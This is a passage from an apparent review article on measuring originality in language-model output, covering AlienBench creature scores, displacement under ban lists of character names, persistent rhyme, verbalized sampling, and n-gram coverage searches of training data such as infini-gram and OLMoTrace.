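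High gravity had the opposite effect. Nine of the ten models scored lower than under the plain prompt, and Luna's average fell to 0.34, so most of its creatures had no atypical features. This is weak evidence of a stronger pull from familiar animals, because a sensible design for a heavy planet is a low, broad animal with thick skin and many short legs, and the rules count all of those features as typical. Features can be familiar because they are good solutions, and the score cannot distinguish a model that chose legs by reasoning from one that never considered anything else.

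### Are models really more inventive than people?

The comparison with people is less secure than the scores suggest, mainly because of differences in length. A description that never mentions reproduction scores 0 for it, the same as one that gives the creature two sexes. People had to write at least 100 words, while Ministral 3's replies averaged 1,916 tokens. The three features on which people departed least often from Earth-like answers were cognition (5%), reproduction (6%) and communication (7%), all of which are easy to leave out of a short description. Some of the people who scored 0 on these features probably imagined nothing in particular, rather than an Earth-like answer.

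Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen accept this as part of the design, since real writers also decide how much to write. They also report departures per 100 tokens. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick have the most, at 0.60, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has the fewest, at 0.09. This measure overcorrects for length, because the score can't exceed 10 however long the reply is. Dividing the number of departures by the number of features the description mentions would be fairer.

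Length probably doesn't explain the differences between prompts. Asking for full biological detail raised the average by only one point and left Luna's score unchanged, while asking for maximum difference raised the average by five points.

Unlike the models, people were also told to include details about the creature's body, movement and senses, and not to describe a creature from a book, film or game. The first instruction may have raised people's scores by making them mention more features. The second ruled out borrowing strange creatures from fiction, which the models were still free to do.

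Scores also depend on the prompt's wording. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen tried five rewordings of the plain prompt, with ten replies per model for each. The median difference in a model's score between two wordings was 1.21 points. Averaged over the ten models, the three rewordings that kept the word "creature" scored between 4.3 and 4.5, close to the original 4.1. The one that asked for a "living being" scored 5.5, and the one that asked for an "organism" scored 6.5. Other words changed as well, but a likely reason for the higher scores is that "creature" suggests an animal, while an organism can be a plant or a fungus. The third group in the study by Ward and Sifonis, who did not have to imagine an animal, also departed more from familiar examples. The gap between the original wording and the "organism" version is slightly larger than the gap between the average model and the average person,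 so a comparison that gave models and people different wordings could have produced almost any result.

The judges are a smaller concern. Their agreement on the total score was 0.913 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed least on the senses, where alpha was only 0.422. Nearly every model also departed most often on this feature, so the least reliable label adds the most to the scores. Dropping it would lower a model's score by 0.87 on average but would barely change the ranking. No human labelled the descriptions, so the agreement shows that the judges apply the rules consistently, but not that they apply them correctly.

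### Far from a dog, close to what?

Even a fair comparison would measure distance from only one kind of familiar example. The defaults in AlienBench describe an animal like a dog or a lizard. A jellyfish has radial symmetry, no head, no sense organs on a head, jet propulsion and a net of nerves instead of a brain. A description that mentioned all five features would score 5 by the rules, which is higher than the average scores of eight of the ten models under the plain prompt. In practice, one of the two creatures that Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen print in full, by Ministral 3, scored 6.00, and the reply includes a comparison to a glowing jellyfish crossed with a winged serpent and a circuit board.

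A larger gap is that the labels cannot distinguish new aliens from ones taken from fiction. The models' training data probably includes decades of science fiction as well as Ward's papers. Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, for example, features a living ocean that covers a planet. A model that returned this ocean under another name would get credit for its symmetry, senses, movement and body plan, although the idea is one of the most famous in the genre. A creature that scores 9 is therefore far from typical Earth animals, but it may still be very close to a well-known fictional alien.

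Measuring that closeness would require a second list of the fictional aliens that people name first in a survey. The labels would also have to record what replaces each familiar feature. Currently, a creature that rolls and one that floats both score 1 for movement, so two very different aliens can match on every label.

The reverse also happens. The other printed creature, by GPT-6 Astra, scored only 2.67, less than half the score of Ministral 3's. Yet both creatures live in the permanent twilight of a planet that always turns the same side to its star. They have translucent bodies with violet and blue colouring, sense heat, and flash their lights to confuse predators. Two examples can't show how common this alien is, but Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen have released all 1,800 descriptions, so anyone can count how many are set on twilight planets.

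## What happens when a model is told to avoid the familiar answer?

On AlienBench, an instruction can move a model far from its usual answers, but the scores don't measure whether the new answers differ from one another. The instruction could replace one default answer with another, for example if everyone who asks for an original alien gets the same glowing jellyfish.

### Isolating the effect of an instruction

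To find out, a researcher can give the same task in three versions:

- **Neutral:** "Invent a new board game."
- **General request:** "Invent a new board game. Be as original as you can."
- **Ban:** "Invent a new board game. It must not be a version of five in a row."

Everything else stays the same, and each version gets the same number of samples. The general request shows whether a model can avoid familiar answers without being given a list of them, and the ban shows what it does when one specific answer is ruled out.

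The banned answers can be chosen from outside evidence of fame or from the model's most common answers in an earlier neutral run. In the second case, the comparison needs a new neutral run, because some answers top the first run partly by luck and would become less common in a new sample even without an instruction.

The extra sentence should be the only difference between the prompts, because rewording alone can have a huge effect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, came across an example while testing whether models can detect concepts that researchers insert into their internal activity. When the open model Qwen3-235B detected an insertion but named the wrong concept, its guess was *apple* 75% of the time. So they looked up the probability that Qwen gives to *apple* in reply to some simple requests:

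| Request | Probability of *apple* |
|---|---|
| Name a word | 97% |
| Name a noun, any noun | 35% |
| Say a word | 21% |
| Pick a random word | 2.4% |
| Name the first word that comes to mind | 2.1% |

Changing "Name a word" to "Pick a random word" nearly eliminates the default answer, but so does asking for the first word that comes to mind, which invites an obvious answer. A test should therefore use several neutral wordings to check whether the instruction to avoid the familiar answer changes the output more than rewording does. It should also measure the whole distribution, because another word can be just as dominant when *apple* has a low probability. For "Name a word", Llama 3.1 405B gives *apple* only 0.01%, but its most likely answer, *Cloud*, gets 18%.

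### Displacement

Suppose the ban on five in a row changes the 100 board games from before as follows. The last column shows what the counts would have been if the lost replies had been spread across the other games in proportion to their original shares.

| | Neutral | Ban | Ban, proportional growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five in a row | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Surrounding territory | 20 | 55 | 40 |
| Races across the board | 10 | 10 | 20 |
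| Games that occur once | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Collision probability | 0.405 | 0.347 | 0.234 |
| Effective number of games | 3.7 | 4.8 | 6.9 |

The fall in the banned answer can be expressed in log-odds:

log-odds of a share p = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The log-odds of five in a row fall from 0.41 to −1.39, a drop of 1.8 nats (units of the natural logarithm), so its odds shrink to a sixth. Using log-odds makes strong and weak defaults comparable. The same sixfold cut in odds that takes this answer from 60% to 20% would take an answer at 95% only to 76%. With 100 samples per prompt, the 95% margin of error on the drop is about 0.6 nats. If the banned answer never appears, its log-odds are minus infinity, so researchers often add 0.5 to each count before calculating.

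The instruction worked well at making the banned answer rarer, but it caused displacement, meaning that the outputs concentrated on another answer instead. Two users who both ask for something other than five in a row still have a 35% chance of getting the same kind of game, compared with 41% without the instruction.

After the ban, the contribution of pairs of five-in-a-row games to the collision probability fell from 0.358 to 0.038. The contribution of pairs of all other games rose from 0.047 to 0.309, which cancelled 82% of that fall.

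Some of that rise is arithmetic, because the 40 replies that named the banned game must now name others. If those replies had spread across the permitted games in proportion to their earlier shares, the collision probability would have dropped to 0.234. The runner-up took more than its proportional share, so the ban also changed the model's preferences among the permitted games. Without this comparison, a researcher could mistake ordinary redistribution for a new attraction. In the One-Word Census, for example, mango already makes up 77% of the answers other than apple, so it would reach 77% of all answers after a ban on apple even if the model's preferences among the other fruits stayed the same.

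### A ban on twenty names

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested how two kinds of instruction, a general request and a ban, affected the names of characters in stories. They generated 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German with 20 models. Each story had to include five pictograms in a fixed order, which the model received as an image or a list of words. Another model extracted 88,919 characters, of whom 57,878 had proper names. The 20 models are variants of about ten, with image input or reasoning switched on or off, so they provide less independent evidence than 20 separate models would.

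Without any instruction about names, a model gave its most common name to 21% of its named characters on average. *Elara* accounted for 18% of named characters in the English stories. These names are defaults but not famous examples, since none of the five most common names in the English stories is among the 100 most popular in US birth records. The study therefore measures how far instructions can weaken a default, which may be easier or harder than weakening the pull of a famous example.

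Mozo Quesada and colleagues measure concentration by the collision probability and split it in two. A name counts as known if it made up at least 2% of a model's named characters without any instruction, and as emergent otherwise:

known part = sum of count × (count − 1) over known names, ÷ (N × (N − 1))

emergent part = the same sum over all other names, ÷ (N × (N − 1))

N is the number of named characters, and the two parts add up to the collision probability. A strategy that removes concentration lowers both parts, while displacement onto new names lowers the known part and raises the emergent one. The split does not detect displacement onto a name that was already fairly common. In the board-game example, territory games had a 20% share from the start, so this rule would count them as known.

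The general request to avoid clichéd names failed. The collision probability rose by 0.011 from a baseline of 0.073, with a 95% interval from −0.005 to +0.026, and 13 of the 20 models did worse. The rise could be chance, but the interval makes a fall of more than 0.005 unlikely, so this is fairly strong evidence that the request doesn't help. One possible reason is that only language models overuse *Elara*, so a model could avoid the clichés of human fiction and still use it.

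The ban gave each model a list of its own 20 most common names. These are the averages for 19 models, together with those for two strategies that monitor names across stories:

| Strategy | Known part | Emergent part | Share of the most common name | Tokens per story, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.070 | 0.002 | 21% | 1 |
| Ban on 20 names | 0.002 | 0.014 | 8% | 1.3 |
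| Reviewer that rejects overused names | 0.002 | 0.008 | 5% | 2.8 |
| Name tracker, strict version | 0.000 | 0.004 | 3% | 3.3 |

The ban almost eliminated the known part, but the emergent part grew sevenfold. Gemma 3 had used *Tiber* 68 times before the ban and used *Hemlock* 44 times after it. Ministral 3 went from 30 uses of *Elias* to 42 of *Veyra*. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect and conclude that ban lists only shift concentration elsewhere.

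Displacement is real and can be severe in a particular model, but the study's averages support a weaker claim because the ban removed most of the repetition. The total collision probability fell 77%, from about 0.072 to 0.016. The rise in the emergent part offset less than a fifth of the fall in the known part, compared with 82% in the board-game example. Some of the rise is arithmetic here too. The five most common names made up 46% of characters at baseline. By a rough calculation, if only those five disappeared and the rest grew in proportion, the emergent part would rise from 0.002 to about 0.007, half of what the study found.

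Llama 3.3 70B, which the averages leave out, is the exception. Without the list of forbidden names, it gave characters proper names in only 12% of its stories. With the list, it used *Zorvath* 78 times and *Zephyrine* 73 times in about 200 stories, and its collision probability rose from 0.028 to 0.081. The list may also prompt the model to name its characters.

Models don't always obey a ban. *Barnaby* was the third most common name in Qwen 3.5's stories from text prompts, with 10 uses, so it should have been on that model's list of banned names. Under the ban, it became the most common, with 25 uses. A list made for one language also works poorly in another, because the 50 most common names in any two of the four languages overlap little.

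The ban also made real first names less common. Mozo Quesada and colleagues checked each character's first name against official records of real names. The share of characters with a recorded name fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. It's unclear whether this makes the stories worse, because an invented name may suit a fantasy story, and the readers who later compared stories for this study saw none written under the ban.

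### Tracking names as they accumulate

A fixed list can't include favourites that appear only after the ban. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore built a method called speculative naming, which updates its record after every story:

1. The model writes a story with placeholders instead of names.
2. It proposes five sets of names for the characters and gives each set a probability.
3. A program scores every name by its share of the model's characters at baseline or its share so far in the current run, whichever is larger. The running count starts to matter after 50 names.
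4. The program chooses a set. The strict version takes the most probable set in which every name scores below 0.02, and if there is none, the set with the lowest total score. A softer version draws a set at random, with weights equal to its stated probability × exp(−λ × its total score), where a larger λ penalises common names more.
5. The program fills in the names and adds them to the count.

The strict version cut the collision probability from 0.073 to 0.004, but the tracking itself accounts for little of this drop. Writing the story first and choosing names afterwards was enough to lower the probability by 0.043. Asking for five sets of names with probabilities, without penalizing common names, lowered it by 0.062, and strict tracking brought the reduction to 0.067. The tracker matters more for models with very strong defaults. *Elara* kept a 9 to 12% share throughout Qwen 3.5's 209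 stories without the tracker, but dropped out early in the run when it was used, and *Kaelen* became the most common name at 4 to 6%.

The result also depends on whether surnames are counted. The main analysis treats *Kaelen Voss* and *Kaelen Thorne* as different names, and around 40% of the names under speculative naming have two parts, compared with 3 to 5% at baseline. If only first names count, the strict version of the tracker scores 0.010 and the reviewer in the table above, which triggers a rewrite whenever a name passes a fixed limit, scores 0.011, so most of the tracker's advantage over this simpler method disappears.

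Three readers, one of them the lead author, compared 44 pairs of stories without knowing which method produced them. Where a majority had a preference, they found the strict version's names more natural in six of eight pairs, but the baseline's story more creative in seven of ten. Either result could easily be chance, so the test can't rule out a moderate loss of quality. Human authors reuse common names, so zero repetition isn't an ideal target, and the strict version repeats names less often than human fiction does.

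### Poems that rhyme anyway

A prompt can also ban a feature, such as rhyme, instead of an answer. Heuser (2025), in *Cultural Collapse*, generated 15,018 poems with nine models, including ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, using 22 prompts. Some prompts asked for rhyme, some ruled it out and some didn't mention it. A program classified a poem as rhymed if at least four lines in ten rhymed. The program also classified poems by human authors, which provide the reference distribution.

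When the prompt ruled out rhyme, 53% of the models' poems still rhymed, down from 95% when the prompt didn't mention it. The 95% rate is higher than even the 84 to 91% for poets born centuries ago, when rhyme was the norm. The program used to detect rhyme found it in only 4% of poems by postwar poets, so false positives can't explain the 53% figure.

The fall from 95% to 53% is 2.8 nats in log-odds, larger than the 1.8 in the board-game example. The instruction therefore had a strong effect, but more than half of the poems still rhymed because the starting rate was so high. Reporting both the drop and the remaining 53% avoids implying that these models either ignore instructions or reliably follow them.

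The rate also varied widely between models. Gemini Pro rhymed against instructions 88% of the time, OLMo 2 83%, the Claude models 50%, the ChatGPT models 36% and Llama 25%. Some of these failures may come from misunderstanding the prompt. Five of the eight prompts in this group were direct requests for a poem without rhyme, but the others were requests for free verse, blank verse or the style of Walt Whitman. Every model except ChatGPT tended to rhyme when asked for blank verse, which is unrhymed by definition. Rhyming because of a misunderstanding of "blank verse" is different from overriding an explicit instruction to write a poem that "does NOT rhyme".

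Heuser calls the tendency "formal stuckness" and describes models as gradually drifting back toward rhyme. The published rates are for whole poems, so they show that rhyme returns but not when it returns within a poem. One could test for drift by measuring the rate of rhyme line by line to see whether it increases as the poem goes on.

### Asking for something unusual

A general request for originality rules out no particular answer and can create a new category with its own default. When Parikh asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit, *durian* made up 44% of the answers and *rambutan* 34%. The request did increase variety, as the models named 12 different fruits, compared with four when the same models were asked simply for a fruit. In the full census, *apple* made up 83% of the plain answers, so two random answers matched at least 69% of the time. For unusual fruits, the figure is about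 31%.

Mango, the usual runner-up, didn't become the most common answer, so the models were not just switching to their second choice of fruit. Durian may well be a canonical exemplar of an unusual fruit, since many people know it for its smell. Determining whether the models show a pull toward it would require knowing how often people give the same answer, and the human norms don't include this category.

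Requests for originality can work better when the task allows more possible answers. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for short stories, unusual uses of objects and advertising slogans. They collected 150 replies for each of 12 tasks. The neutral prompt asked for a response that was "novel and appropriate", and the other version added a request to "stand out from other responses that might be generated". Comparing the two therefore shows the effect of mentioning other responses, not of asking for novelty in general.

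That one sentence raised the average distance between replies, measured as 1 minus their cosine similarity, by 0.04 to 0.06, and increased token use by about 10%. Automatic quality scores rose by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations. The quality score for slogans was based on low reuse of phrases, which is another measure of variety, but quality still rose when Ibrahim and colleagues left slogans out. No human rated the replies. The gain in distance may partly reflect style rather than ideas, because embeddings respond to both, as the request for startling imagery by Schaeffer and colleagues suggested.

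Ibrahim and colleagues also tried directing the model toward particular kinds of answers, rather than only telling it what to avoid. In one version, the model first proposed five broad directions for the task, then wrote 30 replies for each. Combined with the request to stand out, this raised the average distance by 0.13 to 0.25, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4, it used 1.6 times as many tokens as the neutral prompt. Another version showed the model three of its earlier replies and asked for something different. This worked about as well for GPT-5.4 but used 3.7 times as many tokens, because the model had to generate the earlier replies first.

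If every request shows the model the same three representative replies, the new replies can all shift to the same alternative. Ibrahim and colleagues grouped replies by meaning and counted how many each method needed, on average, to spread across the groups as widely as all 150 neutral replies. Showing the same three replies every time took 24 replies, and asking the model to stand out, without examples, took 18. Showing a different set of earlier replies in each request took about seven. Displacement would produce this pattern, although grouping by embeddings can't confirm that the ideas were the same.

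### Asking for several answers at once

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose asking the model for several answers with a probability for each, for example five jokes about coffee instead of one. The prompt doesn't mention familiar answers. It can ask the model to draw from its full range of answers, or only from those with a probability below a limit such as 0.10.

Their explanation is that each kind of request has its own most typical response. A request for a joke gets the most typical joke, while a request for jokes with probabilities gets a spread of jokes, which may resemble the spread in the pretraining data. They tested this by asking for the name of a US state. Direct requests mostly returned California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities that Claude Sonnet 4 gave were close to how often the states appear in a large collection of web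 text. A pull toward famous states could remain when the method draws from the full range, because it aims to restore the variety of the training text, where famous states appear more often than obscure ones.

On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in meaning as direct requests for the same number of responses, and human evaluation scores rose by 25.7%. It recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety, and more capable models gained more. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found no loss of factual accuracy or safety, but quality declined when they asked for too many responses at once.

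These results are hard to compare with ordinary sampling because answers in one reply are not independent. For example, the model can avoid repeating jokes it has already written in that reply. Variety within replies also doesn't guarantee variety across them. If 100 users each ask for five board games and all get the same five, each reply is varied, but the group has seen only five games. To measure the pull, a researcher should take one answer from each reply, chosen at random or by the stated probabilities, and compare across replies. The name study compares across stories, and Elara's steady share in Qwen 3.5's run shows that a model can keep a default even when it offers five options each time.

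The probabilities may also matter less than the list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers in one list. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, adding probabilities changed the coverage score by −6 to +6 percentage points, depending on the model and on where the instruction appeared. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that verbalized sampling consistently did better than lists in creative writing, so the benefit may depend on the task.

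Quality is a bigger concern for small models. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on three open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks included creative writing and mathematics, and another model scored the replies from 1 to 5. They defined novelty as distance from the same model's ordinary replies.

| Method | Quality | Diversity | Novelty |
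|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 3.72 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Verbalized sampling | 2.35 | 2.38 | 3.67 |
| Asking repeatedly for a different answer | 3.00 | 2.81 | 2.94 |
| Ten varied system prompts | 3.50 | 2.95 | 3.05 |
| Ten optimised system prompts | 3.30 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

Verbalized sampling moved the replies furthest from the defaults, but their quality scores fell below 3, the level for a competent reply that fits the task. Incoherent text is also far from a model's usual answers, so a high novelty score means little without a quality score. These results don't contradict the original study, which used much larger models and found that the method works better as models become more capable.

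System prompts are standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. In the last two rows of the table, each reply uses one of ten system prompts, chosen at random. Chen and colleagues propose the optimised set, which comes from a search for prompts that change the model's behaviour in different ways while keeping quality above a threshold. Even the ten prompts written without this search raised diversity by about one point and lowered quality by only 0.22. For anyone who can't track earlier outputs, varying the system prompt at random may be a simple way to avoid giving every user the same replacement answer.

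Denial prompting adds one ban after another. *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses it on programming problems. The model solves a problem, the next prompt forbids a technique from that solution, and the process repeats. For example, if the first program uses a loop, the second can't use loops, and if the second uses recursion, the third can use neither. The model turns to less common techniques as the bans accumulate.

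In the board-game example, a researcher would ban five in a row, then territory games, then races. The sequence would show the order of the model's defaults, and the number of steps before the model ran out of workable games would show how many alternatives it has. Each step depends on the one before, so a whole sequence counts as one sample, and the researcher would need many sequences, each from a fresh conversation.

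In programming, researchers can easily check whether avoiding the familiar answer lowers quality, because a solution either works or doesn't. Lu and colleagues give credit only to solutions that are correct and obey every ban imposed so far. Board games have no equivalent test, so a researcher would need people to play them and judge whether they work.

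## How much of an output can be found word for word in the training text?

To trace where an output's words came from, a researcher can search for sequences of them in the model's training text, if it is public, or in a large sample of the web that can stand in for it. Repeated sampling can't trace this, though it can show that a model keeps returning the same plot. The search works on a single reply, such as the rules of Starline, and needs neither a judge nor a list of famous examples, but it measures only wording.

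### N-gram coverage

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. N-gram coverage is the fraction of a text's words that lie inside runs of at least a given length that also occur in a reference corpus, the collection of text to search. The formula in Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, amounts to:

coverage at minimum length L = words inside shared runs of L or more words ÷ all words in the text

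Suppose a model writes "Beekeepers take turns placing stones on the board until one hive wakes", and the only run of five or more words that also occurs in the corpus is "take turns placing stones on the board". The sentence has 12 words and the shared run has seven, so coverage at a minimum length of five is 7/12, or 58%. Coverage is also 58% at minimum lengths of six and seven, but it is zero at eight because no shared run is that long.

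Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, combine several minimum lengths into one score, the Creativity Index:

Creativity Index = sum of (1 − coverage at L) over a range of values of L

*CreativityPrism* (2025), a set of creativity tests for models, uses lengths from 5 to 12 and divides the sum by 8, so the score ranges from 0 (all copied) to 1 (no shared runs). The sentence about beekeepers scores (3 × 5/12 + 5 × 1) ÷ 8 = 0.78.

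The score depends heavily on the range of lengths averaged. The same sentence scores 0.42 over lengths 5 to 7 and 0.75 over lengths 5 to 11. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, found that this choice can change the gap between two sets of texts by a factor of two, so scores from different studies are hard to compare. Small edits can also change the score sharply. Replacing *stones* with *pebbles* would leave two shared runs of three words each, so coverage would fall to zero at every length from five up unless some document contained the new wording.

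### Searching trillions of words

Reading through trillions of words for every reply would take too long, so search tools build a sorted index of the corpus in advance. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with a toy corpus, the string *aabaca*. The index lists all the string's endings in alphabetical order: *a*, *aabaca*, *abaca*, *aca*, *baca*, *ca*. The four endings that begin with *a* are next to each other, so a program can count the four occurrences of *a* by finding only the first and last of these endings.

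The program searches for a phrase the same way. It looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. About 43 steps would be enough for 5 trillion tokens, the combined size of the four public collections that Liu, Min and colleagues indexed. In a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, their program counts the occurrences of a phrase of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average.

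A text of 300 words contains about 45,000 runs of consecutive words, but a program doesn't have to look up each one. If the run from word 10 to word 18 occurs in the corpus, so does the run from word 11 to word 18, so the search from word 11 can start by checking whether the run still occurs with word 19 added. The search program that Lu, Sclar and colleagues wrote uses this shortcut and needs at most 600 lookups.

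Most companies keep their training data private. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models, which makes an exact search possible. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe in *OLMoTrace*, searches all the training text of these models, including the examples from post-training. For the largest model, this comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works as follows:

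1. It finds every run in the reply that occurs in the training text and isn't part of a longer matching run.
2. It keeps the runs that are longest and contain the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run and ranks them by how well they match the prompt and the reply as a whole.

The tool took an average of 4.5 seconds per reply in a test on 98 conversations. It discards most matches, so the share of a reply that it highlights does not measure how much of the reply appears word for word in the training text.

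When an OLMo model wrote a Tolkien-style story containing "I'm going on an adventure", the tool found the phrase in fan fiction about hobbits. The line is best known from a 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so the fan fiction was probably quoting it too. The search shows where a phrase occurs, not which occurrence the model learned it from. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the output. They rejected influence functions, which are meant to estimate causes, as requiring too much computation for this much data.

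The position of the matches can also be misleading, because longer parts of an output have more room for them. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements and found 86% of the copied tokens in the intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the decision, but a decision may be just a few words long.

### How much did models copy in 2024?

Lu, Sclar and colleagues compared writing by professional writers and historical figures with the output of five models of the time, including GPT-3, ChatGPT and Llama 2. The models continued the first sentence of a novel, poem or speech. The reference corpus contained 900 million web documents. The researchers removed documents that copied or quoted the human texts, so that a famous author's own book would not count as a source.

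People's Creativity Index was 52% higher than the models' average for novels, 31% higher for poems and 115% higher for speeches. When close paraphrases also counted as matches, the gap for novels grew to 102%. The human texts included famous speeches and published books, which set a high standard, so ordinary writers might score closer to the models.

Another result is better evidence of resemblance to particular works. For each novel extract, the researchers searched for the few documents that together covered the most words. It took 13 documents on average to cover half of a model's text and 41 to cover half of a person's. So the models' wording overlapped heavily with a smaller set of documents, but the analysis doesn't show that these documents were famous.

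GPT-4 was harder to test because much of its training text was private or newer than the corpus. Lu, Sclar and colleagues therefore used text from three other models as the reference, and people scored 30% higher than GPT-4. This shows that GPT-4's writing resembles other models' writing more than human writing does, but it doesn't measure how much GPT-4 copies from the web.

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave 11 models 3,696 everyday requests, such as writing a satire about bad coffee or a tutorial on setting up a web server. They counted a character as reproduced if it was part of a string of at least 50 characters, roughly eight to ten words, that also appears in a 10-terabyte collection of web text. The average share of reproduced text ranged from about 7% for Gemini to just over 15% for Claude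 3 Opus.

Creative tasks had the least overlap. Explanatory writing had three to ten times as much, and the overlap reached 27% in encyclopedia articles. For story prompts from Reddit, half of the models' texts contained no matching string. Long matches were rare across all tasks. About 2.5% of all replies contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained a match of 1,000. These figures suggest that although famous stories may shape the plots that models write, they rarely do so through copied passages.

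Aerni and colleagues compared the models with people on Reddit stories, Reddit explanations and film reviews. The median person had no overlap in any of the three. People's film reviews averaged over 7% overlap, mostly because of plagiarism. Of 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied reviews from elsewhere.

Overlap can also come from stock phrasing rather than memory of a particular text. To separate the two, Aerni and colleagues asked models to write news articles about events from before and after their training data ended. The models can't have memorised reports of the later events. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so both stock phrasing and memorised reports seem to contribute.

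### Do instructions reduce copying?

Aerni and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a system prompt that discouraged copying from the internet. Average overlap fell from around 16% to around 6% for the Llama models and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. Some replies still contained copied strings of 600 to 700 characters.

Lu, Sclar and colleagues had less success with general encouragement. They told ChatGPT to "be bold and creative", among other things, and found no significant difference in its Creativity Index. The two results are compatible because only the instruction not to copy refers directly to the behaviour that the researchers measured. The studies also used different models and minimum lengths. A model can follow an instruction not to copy by rewording a familiar idea, so even the large drop for Llama doesn't show that its ideas became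 less familiar.

### Old plots and stock phrases

Suppose a model writes a story about two teenagers from rival families of ice miners on one of Jupiter's moons. They marry in secret, one hears that the other has died but not that the death was faked, and both end up dead. Most readers would recognise *Romeo and Juliet*. But if the story shares no run of five words with any document, its coverage is zero and its Creativity Index is the highest possible.

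Renaming the variables in a program changes its text but not what it does, so code can be used to test how well word-for-word matching finds the source of altered text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of code with renamed variables. It did well on pieces of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked, because each new name broke the match into short runs that many programs share.

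Common phrases cause the opposite error. In the study by Aerni and colleagues, the string "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse" is exactly 50 characters long and counts as reproduced, although two people could easily write it independently. Another string, part of a sentence about microwaves matching a natural frequency, appears on only a few web pages, so it is much better evidence of memorisation.

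A researcher can reduce this error by ignoring runs that occur in many documents, or by subtracting the coverage of human texts on the same task, since people use stock phrases too. Neither step helps in the ice miners example.

Lu, Liu and colleagues tested the Creativity Index on ideas as well as prose:

| Texts | Labelled creative | Labelled uncreative |
|---|---|---|
| Plots | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Solutions to practical problems | 0.76 | 0.75 |
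| Research papers | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The creative solutions to the practical problems used objects in unconventional ways, and the papers were labelled by whether a machine-learning conference had accepted them. The index couldn't separate the groups in either case. It did separate the plots, but the researchers had labelled every human plot creative and every model plot uncreative. That result shows a difference between human and model writing, not between original and familiar plots.

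### What expert readers made of new wording

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read passages of about 400 words. Fifty passages came from *New Yorker* fiction, and two OLMo models wrote another 50 from summaries of that fiction. The writers judged whether each marked expression made sense by itself, fit the passage and seemed novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions. Including a small follow-up on GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the study collected 8,618 judgements.

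Saakyan and colleagues measured n-gram novelty by using infini-gram to estimate how predictable each word was from the longest run of words before it that appears in the training text. When novelty rose by one standard deviation, the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative nearly doubled. Yet writers judged the most novel quarter of expressions not creative 91% of the time.

The 91% is less damaging than it sounds because the writers marked only about 7% of expressions as novel, so almost any automatic measure would mostly pick out expressions they found ordinary. A more useful figure is that about 25% of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the measure were useless. Rare wording is therefore a real but weak sign of creativity, and plain words can be creative in context. One writer praised the line "Even when you're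 here, you're not here" for showing a character's emotional distance.

More novel wording was also less likely to fit its context in the OLMo models' text, but not in people's. For each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty, the odds that an expression fit fell by about 16% for the older OLMo model and 38% for the newer one. GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 showed a similar tendency, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. For example, GPT-5 had a character say blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The phrase is new, but the writers who judged it thought it didn't fit.

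The writers judged individual expressions and did not report whether the plots seemed familiar, so the study can't show how new wording relates to the pull of famous stories.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected human ratings of whole stories, 100 written by people on Reddit and 100 by five models. The correlation between the Creativity Index and rated creativity was 0.07. Its correlation with each of ten other qualities, including originality and surprise, was at most 0.11.

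Saakyan and colleagues found that a higher Creativity Index did predict experts' preferences in a different dataset, where the experts chose between imitations of famous authors by trained writers and by models. The two findings would be consistent if the index mainly separates human from model writing. It would then predict preferences when readers favour the human texts, but not in Tutone and colleagues' study, where readers found the human and model stories about equally creative.

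### Combining new wording with quality

A measure that rewards unusual wording also rewards nonsense. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, therefore combine originality, the fraction of n-grams that don't occur in the model's training text, with a quality score from GPT-4o, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality ÷ (originality + quality)

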